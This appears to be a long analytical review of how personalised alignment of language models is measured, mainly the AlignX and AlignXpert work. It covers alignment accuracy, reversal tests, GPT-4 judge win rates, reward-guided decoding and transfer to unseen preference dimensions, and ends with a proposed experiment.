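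Here π is the probability that the tested model gives a response, and π_ref is the same probability for a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The left side is the tested model's margin in favour of the chosen response, and the right side is the reference model's. Li and colleagues specify in an earlier version of the paper that both models receive the same input.

Suppose that Ruth has chosen a long answer about heat pumps over a short one, and that the models give the two answers these invented log-probabilities:

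| Model | Long answer (chosen) | Short answer (rejected) | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −300 | −100 | −200 | |
| Model X | −280 | −100 | −180 | Correct |
| Model Y | −290 | −85 | −205 | Wrong |

Model X is scored as correct because its margin of −180 is greater than the reference's −200, although it still assigns the short answer a far higher probability. Model Y is scored as wrong, although it gives Ruth's answer a higher probability than the reference does. The result depends on the reference as much as on the tested model, so Model X would also be scored as wrong if the reference margin were −170.

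Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish this rule from ranking accuracy, which checks only whether the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because a model generates text from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to another model's. On one set of ordinary preferences, four well-known chat models had ranking accuracies of only 40% to 42%. Adjusting for length raised these to 53% or 54%.

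The two accuracies can diverge during training. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO, its margins grew steadily, but by the time it did best on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ordered wrongly. A model can therefore gain alignment accuracy without changing how it orders most pairs.

Alignment accuracy has a clear meaning for AlignXpert. Li and colleagues trained both variants from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the score is the share of pairs on which training shifted the model towards the user's choice. Training also aimed directly at increasing this shift. For Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B, the same rule compares two separately trained models, so the score is harder to interpret.

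It also explains how a score can fall well below 50%. Qwen scored 34.56% on P-Soups and only 22% on its style dimension. Under this rule, 22% means only that the reference model's margin in favour of the chosen response was larger than Qwen's on the other 78% of pairs. Qwen may still have given the chosen response the higher probability in many of those pairs. The reference model itself would score 0%, because its margin can never exceed itself. Under the simple rule, 22% would suggest that Qwen had recognised what users wanted and consistently picked the opposite.

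The balance of opposite preferences in P-Soups should prevent such low scores, but only if chosen and rejected responses differ in nothing except those preferences. The responses chosen for users who prefer friendly answers and for those who prefer unfriendly ones may also share another quality, such as following instructions more fully. If Llama favours that quality more than Qwen does, Qwen will do worse for both groups.

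Changing the reference model made little difference to the ranking of models. Li and colleagues repeated the P-Soups test with the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference. The fully trained in-context variant fell from 63.33% to 59.39%, the preference-bridged variant fell from 81.69% to 80.20%, and Qwen stayed near 35%. However, both references come from the Llama family, so a less closely related one might make more difference.

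The same paper contains accuracies calculated in other ways. VPL, the method from Poddar and colleagues, can only score responses, so its 45.45% on P-Soups comes from the simple rule with no reference. GPT-4 got its 83.33% on PRISM by choosing directly between the two responses, so comparing that figure with the in-context variant's 76.69% doesn't show which model predicts users' preferences better.

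### Reversing the user's choices

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model used the persona. Li and colleagues' reversal test on P-Soups gives better evidence because it swaps the user's choices, and a model that follows the user should then change its ranking.

The test reports the original accuracy (A), the accuracy after reversal (B) and a flip rate (F). If F is the share of pairs that the model gets right both times, we can also calculate the shares it gets right only before reversal, only after reversal and neither time. For the in-context variant, A is 76.54%, B is 79.54% and F is 59.97%. For Qwen, they are 34.56%, 64.33% and 5.33%.

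| Outcome | Formula | In-context AlignXpert | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | F | 60% | 5% |
| Right only originally | A − F | 17% | 29% |
| Right only when reversed | B − F | 20% | 59% |
| Wrong both times | 100 − A − B + F | 4% | 6% |

A model that is right only once, either before or after the reversal, has kept the same order while the correct answer changed. Adding the two middle rows shows that AlignXpert kept the same order on 36% of pairs and Qwen on 88%. Qwen's accuracy after reversal was 64.33%, but 59 points of that came from orderings it already had, so its persona made little difference.

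A model that is wrong both times has changed its order in the wrong direction. Qwen moved with the user on 5% of pairs and against the user on 6%, as would be expected if the changes were accidental. All these orderings are relative to the reference model, which also sees the reversed examples, so some changes may come from the reference model.

The division depends on what F means. Li and colleagues define it as how often a model reverses its ordering "to match the reversed persona", but they also include changes "vice versa". If F counts every change of order, including those in the wrong direction, the in-context variant was right both times on 58% of pairs and Qwen on 2%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

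The share of pairs a model gets right both times, minus the share it gets wrong both times, always equals A + B − 100, so it can be calculated without F. This difference is 56 points for the in-context variant and −1 for Qwen. It would be zero for a model that ignored the user or guessed at random. The flip rate is less informative, because random guessing would produce an F of 25% on the first reading and 50% on the second.

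On AlignX's own test set, the flip rate is 37% for the in-context variant and 51% for the preference-bridged one, against 3% to 8% for the ordinary models. With personas made of example choices, the in-context variant's accuracy was 53.07% originally and 52.29% after reversal, a net gain of 5 points. The preference-bridged variant scored 57.16% and 57.19%, a net gain of 14 points. If the flip rate counts pairs the model got right both times, the preference-bridged variant's choices changed in the right direction on 51% of pairs and in the wrong direction on 37%.

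The reversal test on P-Soups is good evidence that AlignXpert follows a user's choices when ranking existing responses, but it provides no evidence about the responses AlignXpert would write for that user.

### Win rates and their judges

A win rate does concern what the systems write. Li and colleagues use the same formula as the original P-Soups evaluation:

win rate = wins / (wins + losses)

The researchers use GPT-4 as the judge. It reads the persona, the prompt and a response from each of two systems, in shuffled order, then picks the response that better suits the user or declares a tie. They use 400 randomly chosen cases from each benchmark. The win rate leaves out ties, so 40 wins, 20 losses and 340 ties would give 67%, the same as 268 wins and 132 losses, even though the judge would rarely have preferred either response in the first example.

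The judge must also infer what the user wants, usually from the same examples as the systems it is judging. This is a serious problem on P-Soups, where the same version of GPT-4 did no better than chance when Li and colleagues prompted it directly to pick the response the user preferred. Yet with GPT-4 as the judge, the in-context variant had a win rate of 68.39% over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on that benchmark. Those wins may reflect something other than users' tastes, such as clearer writing. GPT-4 did much better at identifying preferences on PRISM, so its verdicts deserve more weight there, although they may largely reflect general quality.

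Li and colleagues also asked four people to compare responses on the AlignX test set. Leaving out ties, each variant won about 55% of comparisons with Llama, whereas GPT-4 had given the in-context variant 60% and the preference-bridged variant 52%. The four people agreed with GPT-4 that the in-context variant was the better of the two. But like GPT-4, they were judging on behalf of users they knew only from a persona.

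How reliable a model judge seems depends heavily on whose choices it is compared with. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90.14% of cases. The nine annotators were computer science graduate students choosing the more personalised and useful response for someone else's profile. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, instead compared model judges with the choices of the people described. Agreement was low and inconsistent, though the judges did about as well as other people attempting the same task, and better than them on cases where the model expressed high certainty.

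These findings are compatible, because a model and a student can read a profile the same way and both be wrong about the person. High agreement with outsiders shows that a judge applies a profile as a reasonable reader would. This is useful if the profile clearly states the relevant preference, but it doesn't show that the user would be satisfied.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested satisfaction directly with a personalised tool for searching and summarising research papers. They interviewed 21 people who used it, then asked model judges to predict those people's ratings. The judges never did better than always guessing the most common rating. Balepur and colleagues also found that, of 31 papers on personalisation from a major 2025 conference on language processing, 17 relied on model judges and only two included studies with real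 end users.

Model judges may also overrate visible personalisation. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that people rated personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges widely rated them better. A response that mentions the user's job or hobbies gives a judge clear evidence of personalisation, whether or not the details help.

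### When accuracy and win rate disagree

Which of the two AlignXpert variants looks better can depend on the scoring rule. On PRISM, the in-context variant has an alignment accuracy of 76.69%, compared with 52.43% for the preference-bridged variant. But when GPT-4 compared their written responses, it chose the preference-bridged variant's in 71.62% of decided cases. When GPT-4 compared each variant with Llama, the in-context variant had a win rate of 65% and the preference-bridged variant 69%.

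These figures appear to come from the same trained models. Li and colleagues trained each variant once on all of AlignX and once on a random 7% of it (91,918 examples). They state that every experiment after their main accuracy results uses the 7% versions, and they report the win rates later in the paper. The disagreement would remain even if the win rates came from the fully trained models, because those models' accuracies on PRISM were 68.17% for the in-context variant and 55.86% for the preference-bridged one.

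Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues don't report the number of ties, but a figure of 71.62% requires at least 74 decided comparisons. Even with only 74, two equally good systems would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a thousand.

PRISM is the exception among the four benchmarks. On UF-P-4 and the AlignX test set, the in-context variant leads on both accuracy and win rate. On P-Soups, the accuracies are almost identical and GPT-4 picks the in-context variant slightly more often.

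Nobody has established why PRISM differs. Its pairs contain responses from 2023 models, and a system may rank those poorly but still write good answers of its own. The preference-bridged variant may also write better answers in general, and GPT-4 could reward those answers whether or not they suit the user.

Training can also make a model better at ranking responses but worse at writing them. Chen and colleagues followed a small model through DPO training and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 prompts. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from its starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They suspect that pushing the margin between preferred and rejected responses too far damages the writing ability a model acquired in its original training. The experiment used ordinary preferences, but DPO-style personalised training increases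 the same kind of margin.

### From ranking responses to guiding them

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, examined the step between a reward model and the text it helps to produce. They argue that training a separate language model for every user would cost too much, so a realistic system would keep one language model and use each user's reward model to steer it. In reward-guided decoding, the language model proposes its most probable next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest combined score:

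score(token) = log π(token) + λ × R(token)

The number λ sets how strongly the user's reward counts against the language model's own judgement of what should come next.

Rezk and colleagues introduced policy accuracy to test this combination ("policy" is the technical term for the model that produces the text). For each existing preference pair, they add up the combined scores of all the tokens in each response and count the pair as correct if the chosen response has the higher total. Reward-model accuracy uses the same rule, but policy accuracy applies it to the score that would guide the writing.

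They first tested several methods on Reddit summaries, using 31 people who were left out of the main training and had 100 labelled pairs each. Reward-model accuracy correlated weakly with policy accuracy, with a Kendall's tau of 0.08 to 0.31 depending on the size of the language model. Kendall's tau compares two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship. At 0.08, the one of two methods with the more accurate reward model has only about a 54% chance of also having the higher policy accuracy. At 0.31, the chance is about 65%.

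A reward model's accuracy does not always carry over to the policy it guides. LoRE, which builds each user's reward from a few shared ones, had a reward-model accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. MPU, which trains a small network for each user, had a reward-model accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of only 50% to 55%. The language model scored 62% to 65% with no guidance, so adding MPU's reward made its ordering of responses worse.

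The correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy was also weak on PRISM, with a tau of 0.17 to 0.29. One method, PReF, had a reward model 6 points more accurate than VPL's, but its policy accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower. Only about eight methods have both scores on each dataset, which is too few to measure a correlation precisely. The results are therefore better evidence that large reversals in ranking happen than that the two accuracies are unrelated.

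The PRISM figures in the main comparison also come from just one test pair for each of 139 people, because policy accuracy takes a lot of computation to measure. The best reward model, which pooled everyone's choices and ignored who made them, was right on 78% of those pairs but only 65% of all the available pairs from the same people. It still came first on the larger set, but the 78% figure alone makes the task look much easier than it is.

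Policy accuracy catches some failures that reward-model accuracy misses, but it still compares two finished responses, and the text a system writes may resemble neither.

### Comparing outputs with what people wrote

To test the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and paper titles. A system writes a title for an abstract, and Rezk and colleagues compare it with the author's own. They also made preference pairs, with the author's title as the preferred choice and a similar paper's title as the rejected one. They chose human-written titles for the rejected choice because simple classifiers could spot machine-written ones.

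ROUGE-1, the main measure of similarity, counts shared words. If the author wrote "Do short titles help readers?" and a system wrote "Short titles help readers", the system's title has four of the author's five words and no others. The usual form of the measure combines the shared proportion of each title, four-fifths of the author's and all of the system's, into a score of 89 out of 100.

The table shows results for some of the methods with a language model of 3 billion parameters. The pooled reward models are not personalised.

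| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 44.86 |
| Pooled reward model | 84.96% | 68.28% | 45.14 |
| Pooled reward model, averaged over tokens | 84.69% | 78.02% | 36.43 |
| LoRE | 65.60% | 69.65% | 45.14 |
| Similar past examples in the prompt | – | – | 46.82 |

Neither reward-model accuracy nor policy accuracy predicted ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the generated titles and the authors' own. Across all methods and model sizes, Kendall's tau was always slightly below zero. LoRE's reward model is 19 points less accurate than the first pooled reward model, yet the titles produced with each are equally close to the authors' own. The method with the highest policy accuracy in the table produced the worst titles.

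Rezk and colleagues also calculated a win rate in which each reward model scored the titles it had helped generate. GenARM, another pooled method, scored its own titles above unguided ones in 100% of comparisons at this size, although its titles were less similar to the authors' titles. A system that searches for text with a high reward will produce text that the same reward model scores highly, so this win rate shows that the search worked but provides no independent evidence about the user.

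The simplest method did best with larger models. It picks the user's past examples most similar to the new case and puts them in the prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 48.90, compared with 45.97 for the best reward-guided method and 45.46 for no guidance. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse than no guidance.

Pref-LaMP's preference pairs are a poor test of personal taste, which may explain part of the mismatch. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often find the right one by checking which title fits the abstract. The pooled models reached 85% accuracy with no information about the user. High accuracy on these pairs mostly reflects topic matching, and there is little reason to expect it to predict how closely a system can imitate an author's style.

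Reward-guided decoding may also be at fault. The first pooled reward model and LoRE score almost identically on all three similarity measures that Rezk and colleagues used, which suggests that neither reward changed many words. In that case, a better reward model could hardly have produced better titles. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a reward for a whole response can be divided among its tokens, which is a known source of error. Their results therefore apply to this way of using reward models, and training a language model on the same rewards might give a different ranking.

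Similarity to an author's text is also an imperfect measure of success. "Do brief headings aid readers?" means nearly the same as the title in the earlier example but shares only two of its five words, so it would score 40. BERTScore, another of the three measures, reduces this problem by comparing meaning. Neither measure would show that an author preferred a system's title to their own. Most chatbot requests also have no such text to compare with, because people usually ask for answers they have not written themselves.

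## Does learning some kinds of preference help with others?

Nobody can collect training data for every preference a user might have, so it matters whether learning some preferences helps a model follow others. This could happen in two ways. Preferences may be related, so that knowing someone likes formal answers helps predict whether they like detailed ones. Or a model may learn a general ability to work out what someone likes from a few examples and answer accordingly, which would help even with unrelated preferences.

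Li and colleagues report that AlignXpert adapts well to preferences it was not trained on. The evidence for this depends on how they built AlignX, the model's training data.

### Ninety dimensions and 1.3 million examples

AlignX has 1,311,622 examples. About 93% come from Reddit, where many people reply to the same post. The rest come from three existing alignment datasets, mainly UltraFeedback. The researchers included these datasets to preserve shared values such as helpfulness. They drew the 90 dimensions from three kinds of source.

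| Source | Dimensions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological models of personality and needs, with age and gender | 40 | Agreeableness, need for autonomy, concise or detailed communication |
| Research on AI alignment | 7 | Concern for truthfulness, helpfulness, complexity |
| Tags from content-sharing sites | 43 | Science, parenting, pets, humour |

A user's preferences are like a stance vector, with each dimension marked positive, negative or neutral. Age and gender describe a person, and many of the tags are just topics, so not every dimension is a way a response can suit someone.

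The researchers turned Reddit threads into preference data in four steps.

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rated every reply to a post on all 90 dimensions, using three levels.
2. A clustering program sorted the replies into three groups with similar ratings. It then drew two replies from different groups and labelled one as chosen and the other as rejected.
3. The difference between their ratings gave the directions. If the chosen reply was more detailed, for example, the user was taken to want detail.
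4. A search through other posts found material to serve as the user's persona: 16 replies that resembled the chosen one, and 16 pairs whose chosen and rejected replies resembled the original two. The language model also compared the original replies and described a person who would prefer the chosen one.

The users are simulated, although people wrote the text. No Reddit user chose between the two replies. The search matched the comments in a persona by their ratings, not by author, so they don't come from one person's history.

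Four annotators checked the labels on 500 examples. The language model's labels matched their majority view 85% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 90% of the time. This suggests that the labels describe the text fairly well, but it doesn't show that any real person has the combination of tastes in a persona.

### Two ways of using a persona

Li and colleagues trained both variants of AlignXpert with DPO. The in-context variant must infer which parts of a persona matter, while the preference-bridged variant receives only a list of preferences.

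To make that list, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first labels each item in the persona on the 90 dimensions. A program then averages the labels, drops the dimensions that come out neutral and turns the rest into short phrases, such as "Low Agreeableness", "Concise communication style" and "Likes parenting".

Guan and colleagues describe the same three steps in general terms: define a set of dimensions, estimate the user's preferences from each example, and combine the estimates. They consider the choice of dimensions a significant unsolved problem. This choice matters especially for transfer, because the preference-bridged model gets no information about a preference that the dimensions cannot express.

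### Two headline gains from two models

Li and colleagues tested both variants on PRISM and P-Soups, which they treat as out-of-distribution. They report gains in alignment accuracy of 9.83 points on PRISM and 32.25 on P-Soups over the best ordinary model on each. Those models were Mistral-7B-Instruct on PRISM, with 66.86%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on P-Soups, with 49.44%.

| Variant and share of AlignX used | PRISM | Difference from Mistral | P-Soups | Difference from Llama-3 |
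|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context, 7% | 76.69% | **+9.83** | 76.54% | +27.10 |
| In-context, 100% | 68.17% | +1.31 | 63.33% | +13.89 |
| Preference-bridged, 7% | 52.43% | −14.43 | 76.59% | +27.15 |
| Preference-bridged, 100% | 55.86% | −11.00 | 81.69% | **+32.25** |

No model achieved both headline gains. The model with the large gain on P-Soups did 11 points worse than Mistral on PRISM. Only the in-context variant trained on 7% of the data did much better than the ordinary models on both benchmarks.

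With the full dataset, the in-context variant improved on AlignX's own test, from 70.88% to 75.19%, but lost 8.5 points on PRISM and 13.2 on P-Soups. These losses are too large to be sampling error. Li and colleagues conclude that this variant overfits, meaning it learns patterns specific to its training data.

The preference-bridged variant improved on all three. Its 5.1-point gain on P-Soups is larger than sampling error would explain. Its 3.4-point gain on PRISM is less certain, because with 868 pairs, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time if their errors were independent.

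This comparison does not test whether a wider range of preferences helps. The smaller training set was a random sample of the larger one, so it should cover much the same dimensions. Each model also went through its data once, so the one trained on the full dataset received about 14 times as much training. The in-context variant may have lost accuracy elsewhere because it trained for longer, regardless of what the extra examples contained.

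### Were the P-Soups preferences new?

Li and colleagues describe the three P-Soups dimensions as novel and outside their own list of 90, but in the same paper they say that combinations of the 90 can represent them. The list includes complexity, which is close to expertise, and concise or detailed communication, which is close to informativeness. It also includes agreeableness, humour and a "need for play" that covers fun and laughter, which are close to the friendly, witty style.

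The preference-bridged variant's accuracy is evidence of this overlap. Its only information about a P-Soups user is what the list of 90 dimensions can express, yet it ordered 81.69% of the pairs correctly. It could not have done so if the user's taste had been missing from the list. P-Soups therefore mostly tests this variant on new combinations of known preferences.

AlignXpert had trained mainly on Reddit comments, whereas P-Soups consists of a chatbot's answers to instructions. Applying familiar preferences to a different kind of text is a useful form of transfer, but it is less demanding than following an unfamiliar preference.

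The results for each dimension complicate the picture. These are for the models trained on 7% of the data.

| Model | Expertise | Informativeness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.17% | 56.81% | 51.33% |
| In-context AlignXpert | 85.17% | 60.80% | 83.67% |
| Preference-bridged AlignXpert | 84.50% | 66.11% | 79.17% |

Both variants did worst on informativeness, beating Llama-3 by only 4 and 9 points. The training dimensions included concise or detailed communication, which is nearly the same preference, so informativeness should have been among the easiest if overlap with training were the main reason for success.

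The informativeness pairs may be harder than the others. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, informativeness was the weakest of the three dimensions for six of the seven models that inferred preferences from a full history. Several of those models had no training on AlignX. Alignment accuracy also uses probabilities that are affected by length, which could make preferences about length harder to score.

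PRISM has a similar problem as a test of new preferences. Li and colleagues say it mostly reflects universal values. If so, most of its preferences are not new either, because AlignX includes helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Otherwise, nobody knows which preferences PRISM tests.

AlignXpert does better on P-Soups than on AlignX's own test, which is another sign that P-Soups is an easy case. When the persona consists of example choices, the fully trained variants score only 58% to 60% on AlignX. In P-Soups, all four examples show the same strong preference, and the responses were written to contrast on it. An AlignX persona and its test pair may share only one of 90 dimensions. The high P-Soups scores therefore reflect how clear the examples are as well as how much the model has learned.

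### Humour and pragmatism

Li and colleagues also tested two dimensions they added later, humour (witty or serious) and pragmatism (practical or theoretical). They built 6,355 training examples and 1,000 test examples, gave three models further training on the new dimensions, and compared the results.

| Starting model | Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | In-context | 51.82% |
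| In-context AlignXpert | In-context | 53.55% |
| Preference-bridged AlignXpert | Preference-bridged | 53.73% |

The 1.91% gain in accuracy that the paper claims on new dimensions is the difference between the first and last rows. With 1,000 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the models' errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and two equally good models would differ by at least 1.91 points about four times in ten.

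The errors are not independent, though, because all three models were tested on the same examples. A paired test accounts for this by comparing two models only on the examples where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose AlignXpert alone is right on 40 examples and Llama alone on 20. AlignXpert leads by 2 points, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. If the numbers were 160 and 140, the lead would be the same, but chance would produce such a split about a quarter of the time.

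Li and colleagues report that both AlignXpert variants beat Llama significantly at the 5% level. On 1,000 examples, a paired test would give that result only if the examples that one model got right and the other got wrong numbered at most about 95 for the preference-bridged variant and about 80 for the in-context one. That is possible, but it would mean that the extra training on AlignX changed very few answers. The paper doesn't give these counts. Its accuracies also can't come from a single run on exactly 1,000 examples, because they aren't all multiples of 0.1 percentage points. All three would fit a test of 1,100 examples.

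The experiment measures whether AlignX gives a model a better starting point for learning a new preference. Every model had trained on thousands of examples of humour and pragmatism before the test, so the results don't show whether AlignXpert could follow these preferences without that further training. Answering that would require testing its accuracy before the further training.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. The preference-bridged model differs from Llama in both its starting point and its further training, so only the in-context model, which leads by 1.73 points, is a fair comparison. Even there, AlignXpert had already trained on 91,918 examples in the same format, and that practice may have helped. A model trained on that many examples of a single preference might have done just as well.

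Humour may not have been a new dimension, since it is already one of the 43 tags. The tag records whether someone likes humour as a subject, not whether they want witty answers, but the two should be related. Li and colleagues found that neither new dimension correlated above 0.1 with any of the original 90, and took this as proof that both were new. For humour, the low correlation could also mean that the labels are noisy or that few comments received the tag.

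### When the model is told the preferences

The preference-bridged variant first infers a list of the user's preferences and then applies it, so the two steps can be tested separately. When Li and colleagues replaced the inferred list with the true one, accuracy on AlignX's test rose from 71.10% to 91.36%. They conclude that the main difficulty is inferring what a user wants, and that the model is good at applying preferences it has been given.

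However, the "true" preferences come from the test pair. They list the dimensions on which the chosen reply was rated higher or lower than the rejected one, so they in effect describe the right answer. If Ruth's chosen reply was more detailed, more agreeable and more about science, the list would contain all three, although her past choices might have revealed only that she likes detail. Even perfect inference from her persona would miss the other two. Some of the 20-point gap therefore comes from information that the persona never contained.

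The same applies to personas made of written descriptions, on which the in-context variant scores 91.44%. The language model wrote each description after reading the two replies that the description would later help to rank.

On UF-P-4, where each simulated user cares about one quality such as honesty, giving the model the user's true preference raised accuracy only from 53.09% to 64.00%, so it still ordered more than a third of the pairs wrongly. Inferring preferences is the larger problem on AlignX, but applying a known preference can also be difficult.

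Li and colleagues also checked the inferred preferences one by one. The inference step found 87% of the positive preferences in the true list, but only 36% of those it reported as positive were correct. For a user with ten positive preferences, it would find about nine and add about 16 that were not on the list. Some of the additions may be real features of the persona that didn't matter for the test pair. But a model that receives 25 preferences, most of them irrelevant, will have trouble telling which to follow.

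Research from another group supports the view that better inference helps. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to summarise a user's preferences, rewarding it when the summary helped a second model tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Even when they left the second model unchanged, summaries from the trained model generally produced higher win rates than those from an untrained one.

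### AlignXplore and what a stronger model already knows

Members of the AlignX group then built AlignXplore, which infers a user's preferences by reasoning about their past choices and describes them in ordinary language. The description can mention any taste, not only those covered by the fixed list of 90 dimensions. A separate model reads it and picks the response the user would prefer.

A later version, AlignXplore+, starts from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and is also trained on people's choices of books and news articles. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* tests both versions on AlignX and P-Soups. The table lists each version below the model it started from and gives the average across the three P-Soups dimensions.

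| Model that writes the description | AlignX | P-Soups |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.03% | 62.66% |
| AlignXplore | 66.60% | 75.63% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 62.73% | 82.03% |
| AlignXplore+ | 75.03% | 82.30% |

In the first pair of rows, training on AlignX alone raised accuracy by about 13 points on both AlignX and P-Soups, which looks like strong transfer. In the second pair, the gain was almost as large on AlignX but only 0.3 points on P-Soups. When the models had to write a description from half of the history and then update it, training lowered the P-Soups average by 2 points.

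One explanation is that training teaches a general skill that the weaker model lacked and Qwen3-8B already had. Qwen3-8B did well on the P-Soups task without training on personal preferences if it first put the preference into words. When it chose from the examples without reasoning, it averaged only 42.5%.

Accuracy in the low 80s may also be close to the limit that the P-Soups labels allow, since DeepSeek-R1, a model more than 80 times larger, averaged 80%. But the gains on other unfamiliar tests were small too. AlignXplore+ beat Qwen3-8B by 0.7 points on film choices, 3.7 on choosing responses from past conversations and 2.4 on writing personalised responses. On the three datasets used in training, the average gain was 6.4 points.

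The same paper tests whether preferences learned in one setting help in another. Descriptions based on AlignX users predicted news choices with 74.9% accuracy, but descriptions based on news choices predicted AlignX choices with only 51.1% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The researchers attribute the difference to how little a click on a news story reveals.

No one in this experiment had made both kinds of choice. The researchers matched each AlignX user with the news reader whose history was most similar, and treated the two as one person. Since they matched on the text of the histories, shared topics could explain much of the success. The 74.9% is higher than the 71.4% that AlignXplore+ achieved on the ordinary news test, where it had the reader's own history. The two tests used different items, but it would be surprising if a stranger's Reddit preferences predicted someone's news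 choices better than that person's own reading history did.

### Can one preference predict another?

AlignX is poorly suited to showing whether preferences are related. Li and colleagues found that 99.65% of pairs of dimensions had correlations below 0.5, and concluded that the dimensions are largely independent. But they assembled their users from matching comments, so the correlations show which qualities occur together in Reddit replies, not which preferences occur together in people.

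*PACIFIC* (2026) tests this more directly by having a model use a user's stated preferences in some areas to answer a question about their preference in another. When the stated preferences reflected the same personality trait as the answer, accuracy rose from 46.25% to 82.5%. Preferences reflecting a mixture of traits helped only slightly, and unrelated preferences made the model less accurate.

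So a model can use one preference to predict another if the two are related and the input contains nothing distracting. But the test supplied preferences already sorted by trait, whereas a real user's history mixes preferences about different traits.

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether training on one preference helps with others. Its dataset contains everyday dilemmas, written by GPT-4o, with options that reflect opposite sides of four preferences: taking or avoiding risk, competing or collaborating, immediate or delayed rewards, and intuitive or analytical decisions. The prompt states which side the user prefers, so the model only has to apply the preference.

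Training on 1,000 examples of a single preference gave the best results on that preference but did not transfer well to the others. Training on all four preferences gave more even results. This is evidence against broad transfer, but it comes from only four preferences and small models (3 to 8 billion parameters).

Training a model on one side of a preference can even lower its accuracy on the opposite side. The table shows accuracy before training, after ordinary fine-tuning on one side, and after the researchers' method, which trains on both sides of each dilemma together.

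| Model | Trained side: before, after | Opposite side: before, after | Both sides trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48%, 85% | 64%, 35% | 88%, 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58%, 70% | 74%, 59% | 78%, 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48%, 94% | 55%, 64% | 92%, 86% |

The two Qwen models became worse at following the opposite preference, as if they had learned to favour one kind of option whatever the prompt said. Llama improved at following both preferences. A dataset that includes only people who want brief answers could therefore make some models worse for people who want long ones. This is a reason to include opposing preferences, as AlignX and P-Soups do.

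Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about when transfer should work. They represent preferences as points in a space and derive a limit on the error for any preference in it:

worst error ≤ worst error on a trained preference + L × ε + an allowance for limited data

Here ε is the greatest distance from any preference to the nearest trained one, and L is how fast the error can grow with distance. If the worst error on trained preferences is 10%, and L is 0.2 and ε is 0.5, then the limit is 20% before the allowance. Training on more varied preferences lowers ε, so it should help with the preferences in between.

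The argument covers only preferences that are mixtures of those on a known list, so it gives no guarantee for a dimension unlike any such mixture.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would leave whole dimensions out of training and then test the model on them without further training. Researchers would have to group related dimensions into families, such as humour and the need for play, and leave out one family at a time. If they left out only humour, the model would still learn the same preference from the related dimensions. They would also have to drop every training pair in which the two responses differ on the missing family, because a model can learn from unlabelled differences.

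For each missing family, they would train four models on the same number of examples:

- one on all the other families
- one on a single other family
- one on all the other families, but with personas shuffled so that they no longer match the choices
- one on every family, including the missing one

The shuffled model's score would measure how much comes from practice with the format and from learning what makes a good answer in general. The score of the last model, trained on everything, would measure how much training directly on the preference can add. Suppose the shuffled model scores 50% on the missing family, the model trained on all the other families scores 58%, and the model trained on everything scores 70%. Transfer then accounts for 8 of the possible 20 points of improvement, or 40%. If the model trained on a single family also scored 58%, the skill of using a persona would explain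 the gain, and training on a variety of preferences would have added nothing.

The test pairs should include both directions of each preference, and the researchers should reverse the users' choices to check that the models follow the reversed choices. They should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can differ by a point or two.

The test would have to be larger than the one for humour and pragmatism. If one model was right and the other wrong on 30% of the pairs, the test would need about 950 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy, and about 5,900 for a 2-point difference.

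AlignX could supply the training data for such an experiment, but its simulated users would be a poor final test. The same language model labelled both the personas and the pairs, so a model could succeed by learning how that labeller describes text. The final test would need real people to choose between responses that differ on the missing dimension, and to make enough other choices for a model to learn from.

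## Do results carry over to new people and new subjects?

Adapting to a new user is a different problem from adapting to a new preference. A new user may want brevity, a preference that appears many times in the training data, but nothing in that data shows that this user wants it.

Researchers usually test transfer to new people by training a model on one group of users, adapting it to a few labelled pairs from each unseen user, and measuring its accuracy on that user's remaining pairs. The most useful baseline is a pooled model trained on the same group but not adapted to the new user's labels. Many studies also report accuracy on new pairs from the training users, which is an easier test because the model has already been trained on other choices by the same people.

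### Borrowing from other people

A handful of choices from a new user is too little data to train a reward model from scratch, so methods for new users rely on patterns learned from other people. These methods should work less well the more unusual the new user's preferences are.

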